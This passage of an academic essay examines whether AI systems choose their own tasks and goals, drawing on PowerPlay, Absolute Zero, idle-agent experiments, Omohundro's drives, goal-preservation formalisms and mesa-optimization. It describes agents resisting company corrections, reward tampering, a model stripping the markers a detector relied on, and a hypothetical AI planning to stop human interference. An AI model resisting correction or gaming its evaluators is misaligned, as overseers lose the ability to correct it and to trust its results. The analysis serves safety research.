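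The model picks B whenever its chance of succeeding at B, divided by its chance of succeeding at A, exceeds the value of A divided by the value of B. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 3, the threshold is one third. The ratio of the chances rises from about 0.22 to about 0.53, so the choice flips to B. This happens because practice raises the chance at B by a larger proportion than the chance at A. If it had raised both by the same proportion, the ratio would have stayed at about 0.22 and the model would have kept choosing A.

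Tests could separate the two explanations. If the extra skill came from new tools, the improved model should go back to choosing A when we take them away, whereas the model with changed values would stay with B. Or we could offer a choice between four guaranteed successes at A and one guaranteed success at B. If the values simply add up, a model that values A at 1 and B at 3 takes the four As, and one that values A at 1 and B at 5 takes the B.

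The model would also switch to B, without any gain in skill, if it wrongly came to think its chance of succeeding at B was 0.5. A change in its attitude to risk might also make it switch. Dennis points out that an agent may reasonably prefer a safe action with a small reward to a risky one with a higher expected reward, and a model that worked this way might stay with A even in the middle row. Someone also has to set the rule for combining chances and values.

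The middle row seems the most awkward for safety. A company that tested the weaker model would have seen it choose A every time. The company could be right that the model's objective was harmless and stable, and still be surprised when the stronger model started redesigning the data loader. So self-improvement and task selection can be different in kind without being independent. The same holds for larger menus, including lists of research projects, where the people who wrote the list may not have thought hard about items the earlier model was too weak to attempt.

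### Inventing problems to solve

A menu has to come from somewhere. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a program that writes its own, taking as its model the way infants set themselves small challenges and lose interest once they have mastered them. PowerPlay keeps a problem solver and a record of every task the solver has learned. It then searches for pairs, each made of a new task and a modification to the solver. A pair passes if the program can show three things:

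1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The modified solver can.
3. The modified solver can still do everything on the record.

PowerPlay adopts the first pair that passes, adds the task to the record and starts again. The search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so in effect it looks for the easiest task the solver can't yet do. A task might be to give a certain answer to a certain image, to steer a robot to some place, or to do an old task in less time or with less memory.

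Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and a solver together may be quicker than searching for a solver alone, because the program is free to pick a problem with an easy solution. This freedom could lead it to invent trivial problems forever. He answers that a solver of limited size runs out of room for separate tricks and has to reuse code. Reused code tends to solve many tasks that nobody has tried, and a task the solver can already do no longer counts as new. He concedes that the method is greedy, so a long run of easy tasks may delay a hard and valuable one. He also concedes that the skills it builds may not help with problems that people later set, and may even slow the solver down.

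PowerPlay links task selection to self-improvement more closely than any system described so far. It accepts a new task and a better solver only as a pair. The claim that the two problems are separate therefore can't mean that every system does one without the other. PowerPlay has great freedom over what it learns within the sets of possible tasks and solvers that the user defines, but the acceptance test, which determines what counts as having learned something, stays fixed throughout.

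That freedom was enough to worry Schmidhuber. He warned against running a general version of the program on networked computers where it might acquire more hardware or control physical devices. It would keep setting itself new problems in ways that are hard to predict and might conflict with what people wanted. This could happen without any change in its objective, since a program that looks for problems it can't yet solve might choose to work on opening a locked door.

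### How Absolute Zero works

PowerPlay was mainly a framework. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to language models. People usually train a model to reason by collecting problems with known answers and rewarding the model when it gets them right. In Absolute Zero, one model acts as both a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them, and training improves it in both roles.

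Every problem consists of a short program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. In deduction, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that would produce that output. In induction, it gets some inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes the program.

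1. The proposer sees the type of problem wanted and some earlier examples, with an instruction to write something different. For induction, it sees an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. The Python programming language runs the proposed program. A filter rejects it if it crashes, uses any of a list of forbidden software packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the problems that survive, and Python checks its answers.
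4. Training adjusts the model's weights according to the rewards for both roles.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds. It is 1 − r, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. With eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right twice, 0.125 for one it gets right seven times, and nothing for one it never gets right. Badly formatted responses also incur penalties.

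Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for learnability, but it measures how often the solver currently fails, not how much it later learns. For example, a program might scramble a long number in a complicated way and return 0 or 1. A solver that guessed would be right about half the time, so the proposer would earn about 0.5 for a problem that taught the solver nothing. PowerPlay's test is stricter in this respect, because the modified solver must show that it can do the new task before the program accepts the pair.

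The method still worked fairly well. The benchmarks covered coding and mathematics, and none of their problems appeared in the self-made training set. Scores are average percentages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
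| Llama3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7B coder model, which has about seven billion weights, scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. The gains in mathematics are the most striking, since every exercise was about code. Among the three coder models, the larger ones gained more.

Part of the rise from 40.2 to 50.4 may reflect learning to answer in the expected way, because the coder models had not been through the usual training to follow instructions. A standard Qwen model of the same size that had been through that training already scored 46.7 overall. With the Llama model, a rival method that used problems from people did slightly better, at 20.5 against 19.2. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code.

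Absolute Zero fixed the three types of problem, the checker, the forbidden packages, both reward formulas and the instruction to vary the problems. The model supplied the particular programs and inputs. Because the space of short programs is practically endless, this gave the model much more freedom than picking from a list, but the freedom was still narrow. The model could not choose to work on mathematics instead of Python, or to stop practising.

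The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights, so it would also be a mistake to read it as the model's goal. A model that has learned to write problems of the right difficulty when prompted may have no tendency to write them unprompted. The benchmark scores don't show whether it has, because they only measure how well it answers other people's questions. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the Llama version occasionally produced worrying passages in its written reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment", and they took this as a reason for more work on safety during such training. These occasional passages are hardly evidence of a settled aim, but they do show that a model trained on harmless-looking exercises can still produce worrying reasoning.

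### Models with a free choice

A more direct way to find out what a model would choose is to give it a choice. Some developers offer a model a set of tasks to choose from and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. For example, they can show the model two tasks at a time, ask it to pick one, and use many such picks to rank the tasks.

The two-job example shows why such a ranking is hard to interpret. Suppose a model picks debugging over writing spam nine times in ten. It may have a stable preference for useful work, or it may just be better at debugging. Its training may also have taught it to refuse requests for spam, in which case the test may be measuring that refusal. Testers can rule out some of these explanations by swapping the order of the options, rewording them, matching them for difficulty and allowing the model to decline both. A choice that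 persisted through all of these checks would be good evidence of a consistent disposition to choose, though the model would still be choosing among tasks the testers wrote, because they asked it to.

Giving a model no list of tasks to choose from comes closer to the worry about machines that set their own agenda. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each with no assignment. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself that became the input for the next. It could store and retrieve memories and message a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It could not act on anything else.

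None of the agents stayed idle. Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One run of OpenAI's o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones. It then wrote the code and looked for bugs by reasoning through it, since it couldn't run anything. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agents predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and tried again with a vaguer prediction. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

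The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 did each of the three things once. No agent in any of the eighteen runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

So these models do have different default behaviours, and a company that leaves one idle or gives it a vague instruction should expect it to follow its own defaults. It is much less clear that the agents chose freely. According to the prompt, they had no external task and could do what they wanted, but they were also agents "designed for continuous exploration" who "must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that explores after reading this has arguably done as it was told. Castelfranchi might call this goal adoption, if the agent has any motive for complying.

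The operator had some influence too. One Opus agent's closing reflections on finitude followed a remark by the operator that he was mortal. The consistency across runs is also weaker evidence than it appears. The settings kept randomness low, and three runs that start from the same prompt with little randomness are likely to start in much the same way. (They needn't end up alike, as Grok 4 showed with its randomness set to zero.)

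No agent asked for more capability, though the instrumental convergence thesis might lead one to expect some such requests. But ten cycles is a short time, an agent with no demanding goal has little use for extra capability, and these agents had almost nothing to act on. The models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training text, not to self-awareness, and a similar explanation would fit the lack of requests.

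Asking the agents about their goals would not help much. Szeider gave each of the six models the record of a run, presented as the model's own past, and asked it to rate how much conscious experience it had on a ten-point scale. Ratings for a single record could range from 1 to 9, depending on the model. The question was about experience, not goals, but this disagreement is a reason to doubt self-reports about either.

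Behaviour over time is a better guide. The o3 agent kept working on its ant algorithm for most of a run, which suggests more than a momentary preference, but it was reminded of the project each cycle by its own notes. A harder test would remove the notes, reword the prompt so that it no longer mentioned exploration, and offer an easier project halfway through. There would be some reason to say that the agent had a goal if it kept returning to repellent trails, and much less if it switched to a topic suggested by the new prompt.

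## Whether an agent can choose or change its final goal

If the coding model does have a final goal, fast training code, and can edit every file it consists of, including the one that stores the goal, then it could replace its goal the same way it replaces its profiler, by editing a file. Self-improvement and choosing one's own tasks are closest to being a single problem in this case, because the access needed for the first also allows the second. Most writers on AI risk have held that such a system could change its final goal but would not choose to.

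### Why an agent would keep its goal

The usual argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted", and the transcript of a talk about it, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the argument briefly. Spelled out, it runs:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions that it expects will best achieve its goal.
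2. If it can modify itself, changing its goal is one of those actions.
3. When it compares actions, the only standard it has is its present goal.
4. A future version with a different goal would work towards that goal instead, and would usually achieve less of the present one.
5. So the system will normally reject the change.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books but might acquire the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. A book lover would consider that future terrible.

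Step 3 is hard to deny, since an agent deciding whether to adopt a goal can't base the decision on that goal, which it doesn't have yet. Step 1 requires the system to have one definite goal, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will come to have one, since inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. He thinks a system that examined its own code would remove such flaws, if doing so didn't take too many resources, until it behaved as though it were maximising a single utility function.

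But to break the circle, the system has to give up one of the three preferences, and its present preferences may not determine which. A system that started with inconsistent preferences might therefore settle its final goal while making them consistent. Omohundro's argument that systems will protect their goals would apply only after that.

Step 4 has exceptions, which Omohundro thinks are rare. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding time during which the stored function has the value zero. An agent might delete rarely used parts of a large utility function because it has better uses for the resources needed to store them. It might also deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it. Bostrom lists similar exceptions and adds that an agent might want to become compassionate, or might change its goals because others have preferences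 about them. An agent that others don't trust to keep a bargain could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let them verify this.

In all these cases the old goal justifies the change, so step 3 still holds. But the agent then judges later decisions by the new goal. An agent that acquired a desire for revenge as a deterrent would have no automatic reason to give it up once the threat had passed.

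### Three ways to value an altered future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model of goal change, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. The utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The agent discounts later scores by a factor γ for each step of delay, so the highest total score it can expect is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

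To value an edit to its goal, the agent has to decide which utility function will score the future and which policy, or rule for choosing actions, it will be following then. The three kinds of agent do this differently:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
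- A **realistic** agent also scores the future with its present function, but predicts that its later self will act on the new one.

For the realistic agent, the value of an action is

Q = E[u(this step) + γ × V(later steps under the new policy)],

where E is an average over what might happen and both u and V use the present utility function.

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. We can add our own numbers to this case using the coding model. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the model's work on the training code earns 0.6 a round. If it keeps its goal, its expected discounted total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose that if it types the command, it finishes the current round and then idles, because its new utility function returns 1 whatever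 it does.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent gets its 10 by counting rounds in which it does nothing as perfect. It may care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. The ignorant agent has no wish to change its goal, but it may do so by accident because it sees no difference.

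Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that starts with the best policy by this measure will switch only to policies that do equally well by its original utility function. The Gödel machine follows this pattern because it adopts a new utility function only if the change is acceptable under the old one. An earlier proof in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain in value. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption, so their result also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

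"Harmless" here means harmless by the standard of the first utility function. Suppose the company realises that it should have asked for low memory use, and that a model with this new goal would still speed up the code a little, earning 0.1 a round by the old measure. The realistic agent values the correction at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5, compared with 6 for staying as it is, so it rejects this sensible correction for the same reason it rejects the foolish command. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk with realistic agents.

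The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the utility function's inputs. A realistic chess agent wouldn't change its goal to "always return 1", but it might change the chess program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro describes a robot with a register that counts its victories. If its utility function depends on the number in the register, the robot can simply increase the number, whereas a function based on actual victories gives it no reason to. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that removed the markers its detector relied on similarly raised its score without changing its goal. A safeguard on the utility function therefore wouldn't prevent tampering with the evaluator.

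An agent might begin with a rough utility function and refine it as it learns what people want. If the refinement replaces one function with another, a realistic agent has reason to stop learning. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that starting with no values wouldn't help, because an agent with no motivation would have no reason to learn. An agent that has to learn its values while operating acts on its current values in the meantime, which gives it many opportunities to influence what it learns.

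### Agents that make mistakes

The theorem assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, so it doesn't cover systems that can still improve their decisions. Suppose a new profiler would raise the coding model's earnings from 0.6 to 0.8 a round from the next round onward. Under the realistic formula, the change is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 7.8. By this formula, the model should adopt the new profiler and reject the new goal. But a model that can still improve presumably makes mistakes, and it could make one when deciding what to edit.

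Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an imperfect optimiser that can modify itself. It sometimes takes an action that is slightly worse than the best one, by at most ε (epsilon). After t steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss of future value is the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the discount factor.

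With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.26 at the tenth, 0.74 at the twentieth and 2.1 at the thirtieth. By the forty-fifth step it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. An edit that will ruin all its work from the forty-fifth step onwards lowers its present estimate of value by only about 0.097, so an agent that can overlook errors of 0.1 may allow it. With γ at 0.99, the loss takes nearly 700 steps to become total.

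With errors of knowledge, by contrast, the worst-case loss doesn't grow with time. An agent that always makes the best choice according to a slightly wrong utility function can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 out of 10 with the same numbers. A slightly wrong model of the environment can cause a much larger loss, up to about 9.5 out of 10. The ability to self-modify doesn't increase either worst-case loss.

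These are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself in any way at any time, with nobody able to correct it. Tětek and colleagues say that such agents won't necessarily perform this badly. They also assume that an agent mistaken about its environment isn't mistaken about its own edits. If the coding model deleted a file without realising that the file stored part of its goal, it would be more like the ignorant agent, and the reassuring result about knowledge wouldn't apply. By Omohundro's argument, an imperfect agent still has a reason to protect its goal, but it may not succeed.

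### Totschnig's case for full autonomy

So far, goals have changed through accident, error or calculation. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an agent could also change its final goal for good reasons. He claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone could build such an agent today.

He calls the opposing view the finality argument and begins with two objections to it that he considers inconclusive. The first is that people change their ultimate goals, for example by giving up a political cause to devote themselves to family. Defenders of finality can reply that most people never had a single well-defined final goal, only a jumble of instincts and social influences that prevail at different times. The second is that willingness to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Defenders can reply that this willingness may be a human trait,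 which we have no right to expect in machines.

Totschnig mainly objects to the assumption that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world. He thinks beliefs affect both what a goal means to an agent and whether the agent considers it valid.

The argument about meaning is that an agent understands its goal through its concepts. If it keeps learning, its concepts may change, and with them its understanding of the goal, even if the wording stays the same. Totschnig uses an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a machine told to maximise paper clips has to decide whether an object still counts as one when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. Exact specifications don't remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for instance, refers to light, vacuum and the second. If the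 theories turn out to be wrong, the agent is like someone today whose orders mention phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off.

The coding model could face a small version of this. Suppose its goal is a shorter run, and at first it knows of only one computer with one processor, on which the run takes five hours. Later it learns to divide the work among ten processors, and the run finishes in one hour but uses ten hours of processor time in total. Elapsed time and processor time had always been the same before, so the original goal doesn't determine which one to shorten. Omohundro's rule that an agent judges changes by its present goal doesn't help, because which option the present goal favors depends on the measure used.

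This seems right, and it applies to almost any goal stated in ordinary language. Totschnig adds that such reinterpretation is in practice full autonomy, because the agent determines what its goal will actually be. That seems too strong, since a judge who applies an old law to a new invention has some freedom but can't write whatever law she likes. An agent that cares about its original goal also has a reason to look for the most faithful reading, though people may not like the one it chooses.

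Totschnig considers the argument about validity incontrovertible:

1. An AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are.
2. A goal has force only because of some value that it serves. Without one, it is "irrelevant and moot".
3. So the AI would adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid by the values it recognised.
4. Which values it recognises depends on its understanding of the world, so it may come to drop the goal that people gave it.

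He argues that this should happen whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

The move from step 2 to step 3 is doubtful. An AI might understand that nothing justifies its goal and keep pursuing it anyway. Bostrom discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He will accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday, and he has no reason for this indifference. Parfit thinks it irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. A machine might likewise have no reason for wanting paper clips and still plan well. Totschnig could answer that such a machine lacks a *general* understanding, since it ignores what it knows about reasons. But that would make responsiveness to reasons part of the definition of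 general intelligence, and highly capable planners without that responsiveness might still be possible.

When an agent drops a goal because of a value, it is also unclear whether its final goal has changed. If the coding model gives up on fast code because it values human welfare, a defender of finality can say that welfare was its final goal all along. Totschnig needs a case in which an agent acquires its deepest value by coming to understand something. He thinks people sometimes do this, but the defender can say that they discovered what they already wanted.

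Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paper-clip machine and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under control are unfounded. The possibility that a machine will revise its goal doesn't show that the fear is unfounded, because the machine might also keep its goal or replace it with one just as bad for people. The argument is stronger against the hope of control, because anyone who relies on a permanently fixed goal has to rule revision out.

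### A computer scientist's reply

Dennis responds directly to Totschnig in her commentary. She agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence with a completely rigid idea of a paper clip, but doubts that this proves such a machine impossible. She also thinks the finality argument fails for a simpler reason than his. The argument requires an agent with a perfect model of the world, which no agent can have because the model would have to be as complex as the world itself. An agent might therefore take an action that it wrongly believes won't change its utility function. With limited time, it may also settle for a good-enough action, which might include a change of goal.

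Dennis also asks what values in Totschnig's sense could be inside a computer. One possibility is a hierarchy in which a higher utility function selects lower ones. A machine that ultimately served humanity might make paper clips until there were enough, then switch to another useful object. On Totschnig's definition, this machine isn't fully autonomous because its highest utility function never changes. Dennis isn't sure the definition should exclude it, since many people who watched it work would call it autonomous.

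Dennis suggests that values could also be explicit rules that constrain how a system pursues its goals. Her example is an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which can veto a choice of target based on a symbolic version of the laws of war. The governor doesn't let the weapon change its goal, but Dennis thinks a similar mechanism could require a system to choose a different utility function. If people supplied the rules and the system couldn't alter them, it might change its goals and still be friendly to humans. That would weaken Totschnig's conclusion about control, though Dennis adds that people would have to specify their values accurately.

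### One dispute or two kinds of agent

Some of the disagreement comes from picturing different machines. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* expects advanced AI to have a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs, unlike today's reinforcement learners, which only try to maximise reward. If such an agent also foresees the effects of its edits to itself, Omohundro's conclusion is true almost by definition. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". Totschnig instead has in mind an agent that receives its goal in words and has to work out what they mean and whether to care.

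But there is also a real dispute about whether an agent with a fixed final goal could become as capable as people fear. Totschnig thinks that a general understanding of the world would make such an agent able to choose or change its goal, whereas Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it need not. The mathematics can't decide this, because it takes the utility function as given and doesn't address what a mind would have to be like to keep one.

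A trained language model doesn't fit either picture well. None of its files states its final goal. Its training reward is not part of the model, and the finished model doesn't normally consult that reward when answering a question. A command like the one in the chess example would therefore have nothing to replace. A model that wanted to protect its goals would first have to find out what they were. Omohundro expected early systems to have goals buried in their code in this way and to try to make those goals explicit. If a model's dispositions conflict, though, making its goals explicit could involve the same kind of choice as resolving the circular preference among Memphis, New York and Chicago.

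A language model can often edit its surroundings, such as its prompt, notes and harness, and when it does, it may resemble the ignorant agent. The small model that spoiled its own instructions in He's experiments had no utility function to protect, but it changed what it would do next without foreseeing the result.

Totschnig's point about meaning already applies to such models. He wrote in 2020 that existing systems understood only a narrow domain, such as traffic for a self-driving car, and so their goals could stay fixed. Language models have much broader knowledge and receive their tasks as sentences. A coding model told to "make it faster" has to choose between reducing elapsed time and reducing processor time, and a later model may choose differently.

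There is much less reason to think his point about validity applies. If a model refuses to write spam because of a standard that training gave it, it is closer to Dennis's ethical governor than to an agent that found its own values, even though it may seem to be testing the assignment against its values. Fluent philosophical writing would not settle the matter either. Claude Opus 4.1 produced plenty of it in Szeider's runs, but it had no assignment there that its conclusions could have led it to drop.

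A better test would be to give a model a long job, store its goal in a file it can edit, and see how it responds to three proposed changes: a better profiler, a goal that counts everything as success, and a correction from the company. Most developers would presumably want it to accept the first and third and refuse the second. None of the three agents that Everitt and colleagues define would reliably do this. The hedonistic agent accepts the second change, the ignorant agent can't tell the changes apart, and the realistic agent refuses the correction.

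## Whether greater capability gives a system goals of its own

Arguments about whether an agent would keep its final goal apply only if it has one. A language model has no file that states a final goal, and a chess program has at most a very narrow one. Whether such systems would acquire goals of their own as they became more capable is therefore a separate question. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that purposive behaviour might "emerge spontaneously" from powerful search processes. If he is right, the tool-rewriting model could become something like the project-switching model just by continuing to rewrite its tools.

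*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2020) makes the most direct argument against the idea that greater capability gives a system goals of its own. It argues that a specialised system could become superhuman at its speciality and still never start to pursue anything else.

### Productive desires

Jebari and Lundborg begin with a standard philosophical account of action, named after David Hume, in which an agent acts because of a belief and a desire together. Beliefs are usually compared to a map and desires to destinations, so more accurate beliefs don't give an agent desires. An agent desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring it about, whether or not it has feelings. Jebari and Lundborg think it appropriate to attribute desires wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour, so they attribute them even to a thermostat.

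They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour across many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it leads the rabbit to want different things depending on what it believes. If the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, for example, it will want to eat the salad. A thermostat's desire to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading produces no further desires. A general agent is one with productive desires, and having these is different from being good at something. Cats are general agents but not superintelligent, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, plays chess better than any human but is not a general agent.

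The argument then runs:

1. To act, an agent needs desires as well as beliefs.
2. Learning corrects beliefs but not desires. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window and find out, but nothing out there can show that they ought to want rain.
3. An agent can therefore get a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
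4. A desire can't produce another desire that is more productive than itself.
5. So an agent with only narrow desires will stay specialised, however good its beliefs and planning become.
6. Self-improvement alone therefore can't turn a specialised system into a general agent.

Jebari and Lundborg describe AlphaZero as wanting to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. From this it can derive a narrower desire, to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a general desire to win chess matches, which would give it a reason to persuade people to play against it. By contrast, an AI that wanted as many paper clips as possible would want to play chess if it came to believe that beating AlphaZero would get it more paper clips. If it came to believe that people would try to stop it, it would want to remove the threat.

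The argument covers only "spontaneous emergence", where a specialised agent becomes a general one by improving itself. It does not cover "accidental emergence", where people build a general agent while mistakenly believing it is specialised.

### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 is fairly safe as a claim about people, but it is less clear that it applies to thermostats. If a thermostat has a desire, a rock might as well have a desire to behave like a rock. It seems simpler to say that engineers designed the thermostat to switch on at a certain reading, without mentioning desires. Calling AlphaZero superintelligent raises a similar problem. One common definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many environments, and AlphaZero has very little of that ability. These are mostly disputes about words, but the second affects how widely the argument applies. A system that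 was superintelligent in the broader sense could pursue almost any goal that someone gave it, which AlphaZero can't do.

A more serious objection to premises 2 and 3 is that training itself produces desires. A neural network that will learn the video game StarCraft starts with random weights and no desires. After training, it tries to win, at least in the sense that AlphaZero does. It didn't derive this desire from an earlier one, because it had none. The desire came from the training algorithm's changes to the weights.

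Jebari and Lundborg could say that the training algorithm is an outside influence, which premise 3 allows. But we could equally count the network and its training algorithm as one system, in which case the same desire arises inside the agent. Whether general agency emerges "spontaneously" or "accidentally" would then depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. They might answer that the combined system was a general agent from the start, since it could learn many things. That seems doubtful, because a training algorithm is a blind procedure for adjusting numbers, even if it can produce a general agent.

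The boundary has practical importance for self-improving systems. In Absolute Zero, one model wrote its own exercises and trained on the results, but people had written the reward formulas. A later system might write those too. Its history would still include an outside influence, as premise 3 requires, but that influence could be several rounds back, and nobody may have chosen the resulting desire. Premise 3 can still hold in that case, but it is much less reassuring.

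Natural selection looks like another counterexample, since animals with productive desires descend from organisms without them. Jebari and Lundborg reply that selection pressure is a kind of external programmer, so the desires came from outside. They add that evolution took billions of years and that artificial evolution is slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it, so general agents are more likely to come from deliberate design. But AI developers already guide training, mostly towards greater capability, so they could produce general agency as a by-product much faster than evolution did.

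Premise 4 is close to true by definition. If a person who wants only to win tonight's chess game comes to want money for a coach, and the desire for money can direct behaviour in many situations, then the desire to win was more productive than it looked. It is hard to know beforehand which desires are narrow, because what a desire leads to depends on the agent's beliefs. AlphaZero has no beliefs about anything beyond the board, and it would play the same way if it had a much broader desire but no beliefs connecting that desire to the rest of the world.

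Jebari and Lundborg discuss a system like this, which they call Iron Ore AI. Its goal is to produce pig iron from iron ore, but it knows so little that its makers mistake it for a specialised machine. As it improves, it learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements, that removing them is the most effective way to reach it, and that people would resist. It then starts planning how to stop them from interfering. Jebari and Lundborg agree that building such a machine would be reckless, but they think it unlikely that anyone would do so by mistake, and they leave a full defence of this claim for elsewhere. The exception could make the argument circular. If a specialised system did become a general agent, one could always say that it had been an Iron Ore AI all along. Engineers would need a way to tell the two apart before the system improved, and the argument doesn't include one.

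They reply that people read too much into what machines do in the physical world. For example, someone might assume that an automated lawn mower that found sticks in its way would want to cut down the tree they fell from. But actual machines usually have much more specific instructions than "keep the lawn tidy". A robot vacuum cleaner may just turn at a random angle whenever it bumps into something.

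Jebari and Lundborg give a similar answer on self-preservation. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a computer earns points when its character rescues sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. He says the computer learns to preserve its life. Jebari and Lundborg say it has only learned a sequence of left, right, up and down moves that scores well, and that it wouldn't avoid a different predator in the same maze. They accept that a desire to maximise the number of paper clips in the world might lead to self-preservation. Experiments could therefore test whether a program wants to survive. If it avoided predators it had never met, it would count as wanting to survive on their own view of desire.

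### Models that learn to search

A training process could also produce a model with an objective that nobody gave it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

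A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the standard it uses to judge weights the base objective. If the model it finds also runs a search, they call the model a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its standard the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good results during training.

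Suppose people train an agent to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. When the agent meets blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may use what it has learned about mazes to reach the red objects. It would still be able to navigate new mazes, but it wouldn't be pursuing the objective its trainers intended.

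Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why training might favour search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of options that remain. The training algorithm has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on rules for particular situations, which it has to divide N ways. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a model that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

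(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x². The best choice of x then depends on how varied the situations are.

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Search hardly helps when a system faces two situations, but when it faces a hundred, the best plan is to devote all available resources to search. Training a model on a very wide range of tasks, which is also how developers get broad capability, would therefore make learned search more likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the range of training tasks as one way to make it less likely.

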